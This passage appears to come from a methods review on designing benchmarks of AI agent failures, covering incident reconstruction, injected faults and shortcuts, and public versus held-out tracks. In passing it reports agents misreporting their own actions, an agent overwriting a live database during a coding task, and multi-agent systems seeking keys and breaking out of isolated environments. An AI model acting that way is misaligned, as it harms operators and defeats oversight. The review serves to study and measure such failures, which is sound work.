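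In another check, a model relabelled the 72 incidents from real use without seeing the earlier labels. It agreed with them on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases (92%) and on the root cause in 55 (76%). Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was similar for the two (0.68 and 0.70), because most of the incidents had no attacker and two labellers would often agree on that by chance.

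When a report names several causes, the labellers choose the one closest to the agent's decision as the root-cause label. That makes the labels easier to count, but it removes the evidence that two causes had to occur together. A designer looking for system-level failures should keep the full list of causes.

To rebuild an incident, Wang and colleagues' software agents create an offline environment with the reported hazard and a matched control without it. In one replication, a coding agent has to fix a bug, and the project's tests overwrite a database that the live website also uses. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Code checks the database's final state to determine whether harm occurred, because agents often misreport their own actions.

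This is a good test of the reported cause. Five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of control runs, so the shared database matters. But the hazard and control are only two configurations, and a factorial test of two changes needs four. We therefore can't tell whether the agent's instructions or another tool was also necessary.

Incident reports rarely include the model version, the system prompt, the earlier conversation or the last tool output before the harmful action. Wang and colleagues fill these gaps with neutral defaults, and different defaults can produce different tests. When another model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the original replications, the overall rates of harm were similar, at 11 of 30 runs and 11 of 33. But in 5 of the 11 incidents, the hazard caused harm in one version and not in the other. Each version had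 only about three runs, so chance explains some of these differences. Even so, a reconstruction is one possible version of an incident, and its result may not hold for another.

Parts of an incident may also be impossible to reproduce. In the most widely reported multi-agent case, agents coordinated on a message board that nobody had assigned to them, and some then broke out of their isolated environment. Wang and colleagues reproduced the first step, in which 11 of 35 agents that lacked a key posted requests for it. They didn't attempt the escape because it depended on flaws in the company's own infrastructure. Three of their nine multi-agent replications also included a sentence about scoring or deadlines that was not in the reports. The failures still occurred without that sentence, so it was not essential, but adding it made the reconstructions less faithful.

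Wang and colleagues' headline result is that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the 108 replications, counting a replication as reproduced if any run caused harm. In the main experiment, with five current models, the figure was 57 of 108, or 53%. Older or weaker models then reproduced the harm in another 23, and revisions such as allowing the agent more steps reproduced it in 16 more. The controls, which had the hazard removed, received the same revisions, so the comparison with them remains informative. But the 89% is a poor measure of how often the harm occurs, because the researchers kept trying when the main experiment produced no harm.

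### From one incident to many variations

Designers can get more instances by varying each reconstruction. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) contains 794 test cases derived from 129 anonymised patterns in the security records of Amazon Web Services. The incidents are attacks on cloud accounts that AI agents must investigate, not AI failures, but the method applies to both. The researchers replay each pattern in a controlled cloud environment, which generates real logs. A language model then writes variations with different resource names, regions, timings or attack techniques, and security engineers review them.

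The engineers reject about 15% of the variations because the sequence is unrealistic or leaves too little evidence. This filter may also remove surprising cases that could happen. The risk is greater for system-level failures, since many look implausible until they occur.

Some of the source incidents were false alarms, which Begimher and colleagues turned into real attacks by running malicious actions in the same environment. By the rule above, these cases no longer count as reconstructed, because the original incidents involved no attack. They belong in the injected tier, or in the synthetic tier if a model also rewrote the setting.

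One engineer labelled each case and another reviewed it. The two agreed 94.2% of the time (κ = 0.87) on whether the alert was a real attack, and their lists of the facts an investigation should uncover overlapped by 81.3% on average. A reader might reasonably trust these labels more than those of many observed incidents, while still not counting the cases as observed.

The 794 cases also contain less information than 794 separate incidents would. Each pattern produced about six cases on average, and an agent that understands one is likely to understand its siblings. For groups of equal size *m* whose outcomes have correlation ρ, the effective number of independent cases is roughly

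*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If outcomes for siblings, the instances drawn from the same source incident, had a correlation of 0.5, 794 cases would provide about as much information as 222 independent ones. If siblings always had the same outcome, that number would fall to 129. Benchmark designers should report the number of source incidents beside the number of instances and keep siblings together when estimating uncertainty.

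### Keeping synthetic cases out of frequency claims

The dataset in Bajaj's *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) has 50 failures of deployed AI systems, of which 36 come from public records and 14 are synthetic composites based on anonymised patterns from companies. The composites fill gaps in coverage, and one of her six classes, operational failure, consists entirely of them. She excludes them from every claim about frequency, which is a useful rule for mixed collections.

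Her main result follows the rule. Of the 36 real incidents, 19 (53%) were "silent", meaning that no monitoring alert fired. The incidents are not a random sample, because severe failures are more likely to reach courts and regulators. Even if they were, the 95% interval would run from about 37% to 68%.

Bajaj adds that the share is 52% with the composites included, and takes this to confirm that they introduced no bias. That conclusion is too strong, because whether a composite is silent depends on how its description was written. The similar percentage may only show that the composites resemble the cases already in the collection.

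She also breaks the rule when she describes safety and compliance failures as "co-dominant" with integration failures, at 26% each, and puts evaluation failures at 10%. All three percentages use the full 50 cases. Among the 36 real incidents, safety and compliance accounts for 36%, integration for 28% and evaluation for 14%. Three synthetic integration failures created the tie. She also calls all 50 incidents "real-world" in the abstract. Designers can prevent these errors by having their analysis code reject any frequency calculation that includes an injected or synthetic instance.

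### Checking that the evidence is there

A tier label is useful only if the instance can be traced to its source and contains the evidence for its answer. *What the Window Does Not Contain* provides mechanical checks for this. Its benchmark has 470 questions about company financing documents. A person read each full document and recorded the answer with a supporting quotation, but the language models received only an excerpt, which might not include that evidence. The same problem can arise when someone labels an agent failure from a full trace and the method under test receives only part of it.

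The audit led to eight checks, each prompted by experience with the benchmark.

| Check | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Find each source by its content, never by its file name | The first lookup relied on identifiers and never opened the sources for 150 items |
| Confirm that the quotation occurs in the source | Five quotations did not |
| Confirm that it also occurs in the excerpt | In 34 items it fell outside |
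| Count items as present, absent or not checkable | The audit could not check 49 items, which a simple pass or fail would have hidden |
| Give a specific reason for each rejection | The audit's own errors came to light when the author examined its rejections |
| Try the checker on input known to be good | It had wrongly flagged 8 items whose quotations joined separate passages |
| Separate missing evidence from answers that need a calculation | Each accounted for 17 of the 36 flagged items |
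| Fix the threshold for a repair experiment in advance | The one repair experiment missed its threshold |

When twelve model configurations answered every question 20 times, their answers varied in 25.5% of cases on flagged items and 8.7% on clean ones. To test whether missing evidence caused this, the author moved the excerpt for ten items so that it included the quotation. The rate fell from 26.7% to 20.8% but didn't reach the target of 16.1%, and the interval for the change included zero. This small experiment didn't show that missing evidence made answers unstable, though an item without its evidence is still defective.

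These checks show that the cited evidence exists and is visible, but not that the answer is right. One person labelled the whole benchmark, and a misreading of a correctly quoted passage would pass all eight checks.

### Scoring each tier separately

A single score can hide how a system performs on a small tier. Suppose a benchmark has 20 observed and 180 synthetic instances, and each of two systems runs once on every instance. The table gives their failures, with 95% intervals in brackets.

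| Tier | System A | System B | A minus B, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 12 of 20: 60% (39–78%) | 4 of 20: 20% (8–42%) | +40 (+10 to +62) |
| Synthetic | 20 of 180: 11% (7–17%) | 36 of 180: 20% (15–26%) | −9 (−16 to −1) |
| Pooled | 32 of 200: 16% (12–22%) | 40 of 200: 20% (15–26%) | −4 (−12 to +4) |

System A has the lower pooled failure rate because 90% of the instances are synthetic, but it fails three times as often as System B on observed cases. If the failure rates within each tier stayed the same, A would have the lower pooled rate only while observed cases made up less than about 18% of the benchmark. The designer could therefore reverse the ranking by writing fewer synthetic cases. Weighting the two tiers equally would give A a failure rate of 36% and B one of 20%, but equal weighting is also a choice, and the result still wouldn't measure how often either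 system fails in real use.

The intervals for the individual rates use Wilson's method, which works better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula. With an observed failure rate *p̂* in *n* runs and *z* = 1.96, the limits are

[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The intervals for the differences combine the two systems' Wilson limits and treat their runs as independent. The interval for the observed tier is wide, from 10 to 62 points, but all of it favours B. Adding 20 observed cases to a larger pool gives a narrower interval, but for a different quantity that may not be useful.

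Small tiers also produce results with no failures, which are easy to misread as proof of safety. Setting the chance of *n* clean runs, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate of

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

Twenty clean runs are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as about 15%, and lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 clean runs. Wang and colleagues use the Wilson method to calculate similar bounds for replications that never caused harm, and get about 20% for 15 runs and 11% for 30. But in their main experiment, the 15 runs were usually three from each of five models, and three clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 63% for a single model. Repeating one instance also provides no information about other instances in the tier.

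Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, provide evidence from a neighbouring field that pooled rankings mislead in practice. They audit benchmarks for diagnosing faults in microservices, applications made up of many small programs. A diagnostic method receives measurements from around the time of a failure and ranks the likely causes. Hu and colleagues ran 16 methods on three families of benchmarks, covering 11 applications or traffic scenarios in total. These benchmarks pool results across applications rather than provenance tiers, so the audit supports, by analogy, scoring each tier separately.

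On one benchmark, a method called RCD averaged 34% accuracy across four scenarios, compared with 20% for another called BARO. But in the high-traffic scenario, BARO identified four of the 26 faults and RCD identified none, so BARO would have been the better choice for a busy system.

For each pair of published methods, Hu and colleagues compared one method's average lead over the other with the standard deviation of that lead across applications or scenarios. When the average lead was larger than the standard deviation, it held in every application or scenario in 14 of 15 comparisons. When it was smaller, the lead reversed in at least one application or scenario in 6 of 8 comparisons.

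This pattern is partly arithmetic. Among *k* numbers, none can lie further from the average than (*k* − 1)/√*k* standard deviations, about 1.15 for three numbers and 1.5 for four. Each family had only three or four applications or scenarios, so a lead more than 1.5 times its spread could not reverse in any of them. Comparing the lead with its spread also did little to predict results on a new application. When Hu and colleagues left out one application and ranked the methods on the rest, they got 4 of 19 choices wrong where the lead exceeded the spread and 4 of 17 where it didn't. Publishing the separate scores is therefore safer than relying on the ratio of lead to spread.

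New recordings of the same applications could also overturn a ranking. In a second release covering three applications, 6 of 18 comparisons between published methods reversed, five involving BARO. Its accuracy on one application fell from 85% to 7% because the new recordings included disk measurements, which it nearly always ranked first, whatever the fault. A provenance label should therefore identify the collection and what its designers recorded, as well as the tier.

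Scores also depend on which version of the input files was used. One benchmark came with two versions of its input tables, and on one application a method called CIRCA beat RCD by 32 points with the reduced version but lost by 10 with the full one. In another case, a duplicated column heading in 50 of 125 files caused CIRCA to fail and return the columns in their original order, which the benchmark scored as a real answer. Removing the duplicate raised CIRCA's accuracy from 43% to 67%.

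Readers can investigate such problems only if they have the result for every instance. Hu and colleagues found that none of the 21 papers whose releases they could reach provided enough to recompute all its main comparisons. Per-instance results also matter for comparing systems A and B, because their totals of 12 and 4 failures don't show which instances each system failed. If B's four failures are all among A's twelve, A alone fails on eight instances and B alone on none, and an exact test gives *p* ≈ 0.008. If the failures don't overlap, A alone fails on twelve and B alone on four, and *p* ≈ 0.08.

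## Checking injected failures for shortcuts

Designers inject faults because natural failures are scarce and the location of an injected fault is known. But injection can change a run in ways that a natural failure would not. A *detector* (any method that looks for failures) may then score well by picking up a mark left by the injection, called a *shortcut*. A high score that depends on a shortcut is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on real failures.

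*CatchBench* is a useful case because its designers looked for shortcuts in their own data and published what they found.

### What CatchBench measures

The benchmark scores 72 methods of auditing agents, from simple rules to language models. It has separate score tables for three amounts of evidence. Before a run, an auditor sees only the agent's permissions and stated task. During the run it sees a growing part of the trace, and afterwards the whole trace. If all the results were combined into one score, nobody could tell whether a poor result came from a weak method or too little evidence. Most of the tables can't be compared because their data and metrics differ. The exception is a test that gives the same methods the first 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the same runs.

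The traces come from three existing collections. Who&When has 126 failed multi-agent runs in which people marked the decisive mistake. SWE-Gym has 376 software-repair runs, half of them failures, and tau-bench has 660 customer-service runs, of which 363 failed. For the board that covers evidence before a run, the designers assembled 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. The auditor has to flag permissions the agent doesn't need.

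### A perfect score from the order of a list

The designers tag every configuration with its label process, and they score each source separately. The scores are F1 values, which combine precision *P* (the share of flagged permissions that really are excessive) and recall *R* (the share of excessive permissions that the method flags):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A method that flags every permission has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to *p*, the share of permissions that are excessive, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). An auditor has to beat this score to be useful.

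| Source | Configurations | Label process | F1 for flagging everything | Best F1 among the auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 298 | Two language models agree | 0.388 | 0.518 |
| n8n | 219 | Two language models agree | 0.154 | 0.528 |
| MCP | 144 | Two language models agree | 0.640* | 0.744* |
| InjecAgent | 340 | User's tool is needed, attacker's tools are excessive | 0.750 | 0.990 |
| SWE-agent | 130 | Permissions unused in one run count as excessive | 0.574 | 0.574 |
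| Synthetic | 56 | Designers added excessive permissions | 0.763 | 0.972 |

*Without one server that declares 622 permissions. With it, the best method's lead falls to 0.008.

The software that built the InjecAgent configurations always listed the user's tool first and the attacker's tools after it. A rule that keeps the first permission and flags the rest, without looking at any names, therefore catches all 510 excessive permissions with no false alarms. The same rule scores 0.446 on CrewAI and 0.106 on n8n. A language model may have reached 0.990 on InjecAgent by understanding the tools, but we can't tell from the score whether it did.

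The labelling process can also favour particular auditors. Two language models labelled three of the sources, where a permission counts as excessive only if both models flagged it. Either model would therefore catch every excessive permission in those sources if it entered as an auditor. A third model, which had no part in the labelling, scores 0.703 on the configurations that all three models judged, while the two labelling models would score 0.824 and 0.955. Only the third model appears on the leaderboard.

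Natural failures can also contain shortcuts. Failed runs in the SWE-Gym sample tend to be shorter than successful ones, so a detector can partly predict failure from length. The designers tested whether adding information about how steps depend on each other improved the prediction. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random failed run above a random successful one. AUC rose by 0.147 when the comparison model used a straight-line relationship between length and failure, but changed by −0.005 (95% interval −0.026 to 0.015) when the model allowed a curve. They tried the curve after seeing the first result, so this finding is exploratory. On tau-bench, AUC rose by about 0.045 with either model.

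### Five tests for a planted fault

The designers planted two kinds of fault in recorded runs to get failures with known causes. In a *stale read*, a step relies on outdated information. In *dropped grounding*, a step acts without information it should have taken from an earlier step.

The designers made two sets of injected failures. The *file-level set* starts from 188 successful SWE-Gym runs, in which software had linked each step that handles a file to the previous step that handled the same file. The designers changed a link to point to an older step, which created a stale read, or deleted it, which created dropped grounding. For the *value-level set*, they changed one value in a tau-bench tool call, such as an order number, and recomputed the links from the altered record.

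A set has to pass five tests before its results count as evidence.

| Test | Requirement | File-level set | Value-level set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented fault | The fault matches a known way in which agents fail | Pass | Undetermined |
| No trivial detector | Knowing how the designers built the data is not enough to find the fault | Fail | Undetermined |
| Comparable distributions | Injected runs resemble clean runs overall | Undetermined | Undetermined |
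| Detector-independent labels | No detector has a part in choosing the correct answer | Pass | Pass |
| Human validation | People confirm that the planted step is a real fault | Not met | Not met |

The documented-fault test rules out arbitrary damage that no agent would suffer. It is fairly weak, because a fault can be of a documented type and still be an unrealistic example of it. The value-level set got no clear verdict, partly because tau-bench has few places for a stale read. The designers found 16 usable sites, in 6 of the 660 runs, compared with 2,077 sites in 614 runs for dropped grounding. They explain that agents in tau-bench mostly overwrite their own values, whereas a stale read requires someone else to change a value after the agent has read it. The shortage therefore affects the fault closer to a system-level failure. The designers plan to try AppWorld, where one app can overwrite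 data that came from another.

To check whether a trivial detector could find the injected failures, the designers wrote *construction-only baselines*, detectors that use knowledge of how the data was built and nothing about failures. In the file-level set, every link in a clean run points to the previous step on the same file, so any link that breaks this pattern must be planted. A baseline that looked for such links ranked the planted step first in all 188 injected runs and raised no alarm in the 188 clean originals. The result was the same for five random placements of the faults.

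The file-level set has another leak, because a stale read can only be injected where a link already exists. A rule that picks any step with a link finds 17.3% of the stale reads, while random guessing finds 2.9%. The designers can remove this advantage by letting detectors choose only among steps where the fault could have been injected, but the broken pattern is still visible among those steps.

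On dropped grounding in the value-level set, none of six baselines beat random guessing by more than 3.4 percentage points, within the designers' limit of 5. This result is reassuring only if the baselines can detect a mark when one is present. The designers checked this by planting artificial marks, and could show it for only three of the six. The untested baselines include the one that came closest to the limit. The designers had also adjusted how they chose replacement values after seeing earlier results from these checks, so passing them afterwards is weak evidence. They accept that a future set needs a fixed planting method.

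None of the six baselines appears to cover another possible shortcut. The designers change only the value in the tool call, so the tool's reply still matches the original call. If the altered call requests one order and the reply describes another, the mismatch reveals the planted step.

The checking code can be wrong. An early version left the planted step out of the list of possible answers, so every method scored zero and all six baselines appeared to fail the check. The designers noticed because they had included an *oracle*, a detector that knows the definition of the fault and should always find it.

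**Comparable distributions.** In the file-level set, dropped grounding cuts the average number of links per run from 7.9 to 6.9, while stale reads leave the average for their runs at 9.2. The designers set no threshold for an acceptable difference, so whether the distributions are comparable is undetermined. A threshold is hard to choose because any fault has to change something. Comparing planted failures with natural ones of the same kind would be more informative, but too few natural ones are available.

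**Detector-independent labels.** Both sets pass because the designers recorded each fault's location when they planted it. The label therefore points to the edited step, but the edit may not amount to a failure. In the file-level set, every run had already succeeded before it was edited, so no later step shows the edit's consequences.

**Human validation.** People reading the altered runs could judge whether the planted step is a real fault, but nobody has yet done this for either set.

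Since neither set passed all five tests, the designers publish the results as "mechanism diagnostics" and don't treat them as evidence. This seems right. In the file-level set, for example, a detector based on the length of links finds 70.3% of the stale reads. These stale reads were made with long links, so the result confirms that the detector responds to long links, but it doesn't show that the detector would find real stale reads. The five tests are also unproven. Without a set that passes them, there is no evidence yet that results on such a set would predict performance on natural failures.

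### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A fault can be free of shortcuts and still be unlike any that occurs in practice. Software engineers have studied this problem for longer than AI researchers. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares two ways of planting bugs in OpenStack, a collection of programs for running cloud services. A rule-based tool made changes from a fixed catalogue, such as deleting a function call. Two language models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, wrote new faults after further training on 5,007 real bugs from Python projects. Each run had one altered function and did the same job, which included starting a virtual machine and attaching a storage volume to it.

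All three injectors produced a usable fault for 37 of the functions, 20 of them in Nova, the service that runs the virtual machines.

| Outcome | Rule-based | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered code ran (of 37) | 34 | 36 | 37 |
| Observable failure (of 37) | 19 | 18 | 22 |
| Service crashed at start-up (of 20 in Nova) | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Silent failure (of 20 in Nova) | 7 | 2 | 4 |

The overall failure rates are similar, but the language models caused more crashes, while the rule-based tool caused more silent failures, in which the system reports success but the result is unusable. The numbers are small, and De Rosa and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive.

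The choice of injector also affected how far failures spread. Across all 122 runs, 11 of the 43 rule-based faults (26%) affected another component without bringing down the whole system, compared with 8 of the 79 model-written faults (10%). Some of this difference may come from the choice of functions, because these totals include functions that not all three injectors altered. It is still relevant to a designer interested in interactions between components. Even the failures that spread began with a broken function, so they are not system-level failures in the strict sense.

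The study compares the injectors with each other and not with natural failures, so it can't show which is more realistic. Training an injector on real bugs doesn't guarantee that it will produce realistic ones. The automatic checks confirmed that the new code would compile, but not that it contained a single plausible mistake.

*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports both tests with planted failures and failures in real use for the same system, a memory store for AI agents. The authors are describing their own product, and nobody else has confirmed their account. They ran eleven test scenarios 200 times each, covering problems such as a failed backup and one customer trying to read another's data. The system behaved correctly in 2,199 of the 2,200 runs. However, during a month of use on two machines, they found ten failures, all present while the scenarios passed.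 One monitor reported that search was healthy while part of it had been off for over an hour.

The count of ten should be seven. Two of the ten are errors in the developers' previous paper (a misleading cost figure and a benchmark command that ran an outdated version). Bhardwaj and colleagues write that the scenarios found none of the ten, but by their own account they discovered another when they investigated the single failed run. They don't know how many other failures they missed, so the report can't give a detection rate for planted tests.

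One of the defects they found is a clear system-level failure. The memory store has a learning component that should favour the search methods whose results agents later use. One component gave some searches a placeholder session name, and another ignored placeholder names because they don't belong to real conversations. Each rule was sensible, but together they stopped feedback from those searches from reaching the learning component. The day before the repair, all 188 recorded searches had placeholder names.

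None of the eleven scenarios tested the learner, so they could not have caught this failure. The problem was coverage more than realism, since the planted faults may have been good tests of backups and privacy. Developers plant the failures they can imagine, and this one depended on an interaction they hadn't considered.

### The case for planting faults

After Bhardwaj and colleagues understood the naming defect, they reproduced it deliberately. They ran 120 searches with placeholder names, and the learner received no feedback. With real conversation names, all 120 searches produced feedback, and the learner changed its estimates for all 82 search settings it had tried. In a third version, the names were real but the agent then did something unrelated to the search results, and the estimates did not change. These tests are much better evidence about the cause than the operating records,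 because several defects had overlapped in the live system and the developers could not tell how much of the original problem each had caused.

Planting failures also lets designers cover mechanisms evenly instead of relying on whichever failures occur. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tests whether language models can trace a failure to its origin. Its software generates workflows in which an agent must update a particular record. To plant a fault, the software makes one component choose a valid reference to the wrong record. The reference causes no visible trouble until a later step uses it. The benchmark has 216 of these faults, 24 at each of nine components, and 96 clean runs.

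The faults come in pairs that have the same task, workflow and final error but start at different components. A detector that takes the shortcut of relying only on these shared features will give the same answer for both runs, so it can identify the origin correctly at most half the time.

With the full trace, five language models identified the exact origin of the failure in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. When Zhu and Pu reduced the trace to basic information such as event types and statuses, the models still detected failed runs with F1 scores of at least 0.995, but they found the origin in at most 0.5% of cases. The final status shows that a run failed but not why, so scoring only detection would have rewarded models for reading that status.

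Controlled faults also let designers test whether a model reports that the evidence is insufficient. Zhu and Pu hide some of the information to create pairs of runs that look identical to the model but have different origins, so the correct response is that the origin can't be determined. Designers would find it very hard to build such a test from natural failures, because they would need to know the true cause of each one and find two that left the same record. When told to check the evidence before answering, three of the five models gave fewer unsupported answers, but the other two still named a single origin every time.

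Zhu and Pu repeated the main analysis on a held-out set and found the same pattern. But the same family of generators produced both sets, so a shortcut the generators introduced would probably appear in both. Testing on faults planted by a different method would be a stronger check.

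## Public, held-out and reserve tracks

Keeping instances secret doesn't remove a shortcut that the public and hidden instances share. So designers have to decide how the hidden instances should differ from the public ones, as well as who may see each track.

### What each track is for

A benchmark can have up to four kinds of track.

| Track | Who sees the instances | Who runs the system | What the developer gets back | Purpose |
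|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public development | Everyone | The developer | Every output and score | Finding faults and tuning |
| Semi-private scoring | The host, and the company whose servers run the model | The host | A score | Comparing new systems as they appear |
| Private final scoring | The host and a few trusted people | The host, on closed machines | A final score | Settling a competition |
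| Unused reserve | The host | Nobody until the host needs it | Nothing | Replacing a set that leaks or wears out |

Semi-private tracks exist because many companies run their best models only on their own servers. To test such a model, the host has to send it the questions, and the company could keep a copy. A private track avoids this risk, but the developer has to hand over the whole system. On both tracks the host should return few scores, because each one gives developers a hint about the hidden questions.

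Designers also need development instances. In one task family of *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, a 1,000-token limit cut off nearly every reply from the agent that allocates work. Tests on development instances led to a new limit of 16,384 tokens and left the held-out instances untouched.

### ARC Prize's three sets

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The third consists of interactive games. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* sets out the access rules in useful detail, although the benchmarks don't test for system-level failures.

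Anyone can download the public tasks. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models through their APIs, which let outside software use models running on the companies' servers. Every company must agree to keep no copy of the tasks, a policy called zero data retention. ARC Prize also leaves web search off, because a search query could leak a task onto the web. It still expects some leakage over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

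ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Only a few trusted parties have access to the private set, which decides the ARC Prize competition. The best of the 1,455 teams in 2025 scored 24% on the private set.

A benchmark host has no easy way to check that a company keeps a data-retention agreement. ARC Prize can remove results and bar a company that breaks the rules, but only after it discovers the violation.

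ARC Prize watches the gap between public and semi-private scores. Developers can train on the public tasks, so public scores are more likely to be inflated. If the gap narrows over time, ARC Prize takes this as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have become known too. But the gap also narrows when models improve at everything and both scores approach 100%. On ARC-AGI-3, the public tasks are harder, so ARC Prize expects the semi-private score to be higher. A leak of the semi-private tasks would therefore widen the gap instead, while training on the public tasks would narrow it.

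ARC Prize also uses the gap to vet open-source entries. It accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results differ by no more than 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The 3-point limit is tight for a set of 120 tasks. If a system can solve half of all tasks of this kind, its score on a random 120 has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 120) ≈ 4.6 percentage points,

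so chance alone would move the score more than 3 points from its true level about half the time. Matching the difficulty of the two sets, as ARC Prize has tried to do, reduces this problem. The 15-point limit has the opposite weakness, since a system could gain several points by memorising public tasks and still qualify. Neither limit would catch a developer who had trained on both sets, because both scores would rise together.

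### NitiBench+ and its reserve

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) turns Thai court decisions into 1,670 test items. Each item gives the facts of a case, and the model has to supply the verdict, the reasoning and the relevant sections of law. Three language models grade the answers from 0 to 10. In one setting the model is an agent with a tool for searching the statutes, so the score depends on both the model and the tool.

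The test track has 500 items, 29 or 30 from each of 17 areas of law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues run every model on it themselves and never publish the items. They drew a public validation track of 498 items in the same way and kept the other 672 as a reserve to replace the test track if it leaks.

To find out whether the tracks are equally hard, they ran 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on all 1,670 items. Test and validation scores differed by 0.05 points on average and by 0.16 at most. They will take a validation score far above the test score to mean that a model was trained on the public items. The 13 models provide a useful baseline, but they answered each item three times, while most of the other 20 models on the leaderboard answered once. Scores based on one answer per item are noisier, so a gap slightly above 0.16 would be weak evidence of such training. The check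 would also miss a model trained on the original court decisions, because this would raise both scores.

The reserve is less useful than its size suggests, because a replacement test drawn from it would have a different mix of legal areas and its scores wouldn't be comparable with the old ones. Three tracks with 29 items per area need 87 items from each area, and 8 of the 17 areas have fewer. The smallest has 56, so the reserve can contain hardly any items from it.

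Some of the reserve items also share a question with an item in the test or the validation track. Different court decisions can raise the same question, and the designers allowed each question to appear in up to two items. They used each question at most once across the test and validation tracks, so any second item on those questions must be in the reserve. A leak of the test would partly expose the reserve items that share its questions, and those that share questions with the validation track are already partly exposed.

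The reserve has also been used already. The 13 models ran on the researchers' own machines, but the three grading models belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and another Anthropic model extracted the items from the court decisions. Whether the reserve is still secret depends on what data those companies keep. A stricter design would not show reserve items to any outside model until the host needs them.

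Akarajaradwong and colleagues don't release the statute database, the search tool or the harness, so outside developers can practise with the model alone, or with the right sections of law supplied, but not with the search agent. If the model and the tool fail together, developers first see the failure in a hidden score and have no public version in which to investigate it.

### Content hashes in AgentFairBench

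A host who keeps items secret could also change them after seeing the results. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tries to rule this out by publishing hashes. The benchmark tests whether a model treats job applicants, borrowers and patients differently when only the name changes. Each profile comes in six versions, with names that suggest different races and genders. Each decision is a single model call without tools, so despite its name the benchmark tests a component more than a system.

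Developers run the public split themselves and submit their records. If the maintainers can access the model, they run the private split and publish a verified score. Otherwise, they recompute the score from the submitted records, or mark the entry as self-reported if there are none. Every result in the paper is self-reported, including the researchers' own, so the maintainers have not yet verified any scores on the private split.

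A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the file. Morla and colleagues publish a list with the private split's size, its mix of domains and difficulty levels, the construction rules, a shortened hash for every item and one hash for the whole file. They say an outsider can use this list to confirm that the split existed before any entry was scored, has the stated composition and hasn't changed since. This is an overstatement, because most of these checks require access to the items.

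| Question | With the hashes alone | With the items as well |
|---|---|---|
| Did the host fix the list before the first entry? | Yes, if a dated public copy exists | Yes |
| Are the current items the ones the host fixed? | No | Yes |
| Do the items have the stated mix? | No | Yes |
| Are the items well made and the labels right? | No | Only by reading them |
| Did the host use these items to score an entry? | No | Only by running the entry again |

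Publishing hashes is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and makes later cheating easier to expose. Anyone who knows the construction rules of a template-based benchmark can generate likely items, hash them and look for a match, so the host should add a long secret random string to each item before hashing it. The host should also publish full-length hashes, because a dishonest host can prepare two different items with the same *b*-bit hash in about 2<sup>*b*/2</sup> attempts. For a 64-bit hash, that is roughly 4 billion attempts, which an ordinary computer can manage.

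Morla and colleagues assessed the quality of the items separately by having one practitioner in each domain rate every profile. The practitioners agreed with 40 of the 48 difficulty labels.

### Choosing what to hold out

A hidden instance can still be almost identical to a public one. What has to be new in the hidden track depends on the claim designers want to make.

| What is new | Example | What a good score supports |
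|---|---|---|
| Instances | Another customer and account in the bank example | The method works on more cases of the same kind |
| Task families | Hospital bookings instead of bank payments | It works on a different kind of task |
| Failure mechanisms | An outdated record instead of an unwanted permission | It finds faults that its developers didn't practise on |
| Component combinations | A familiar prompt with a familiar memory, never seen together | It handles interactions it hasn't met |
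| Team structures | Agents that all exchange messages instead of reporting to one | It doesn't depend on one arrangement of agents |

New combinations and team structures matter most for a system-level claim. To test a new combination fairly, designers should include each of its components in the public track, but only in other combinations. Otherwise a poor score may only reflect an unfamiliar component. For example, ten prompts and ten memories make 100 pairs. A designer could hide 20 of them, with each prompt and each memory appearing in two hidden pairs, and publish the other 80.

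*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* uses a careful but narrow held-out split. Its main suite covers two task families and four mechanisms, such as delivering a message to the right agent or keeping shared records up to date. Ten instances of each combination make 80 frozen challenges. One instance of each combination was used for development, and the remaining 72 challenges were held out and not run until the formal evaluation. Every challenge uses the same team of five agents, in which three supply reports, one combines them and one submits the answer. The paper describes the held-out set as a test of new instances of known families and mechanisms.

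The same study tried its diagnostic prompts on Co-STORM, a multi-agent system built by other developers. Removing irrelevant records shouldn't change a diagnosis. With one prompt, the language model kept its diagnosis in all 287 valid pairs from the benchmark, but in only 13 of 28 pairs from Co-STORM. It met another requirement, answering "unknown" when the decisive record is missing, in all 28 Co-STORM pairs. The size of the drop is uncertain because the tasks differed and the 28 pairs came from only ten of them, but the perfect result on the benchmark's own instances did not predict the drop.

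For a claim about new families, the sample size is the number of families held out, so more hidden instances from the same families wouldn't have helped. If a method handles both of two randomly chosen new families, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of families it can't handle is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/2</sup>, or about 78%, however many instances each family contains.

### How a random split leaks

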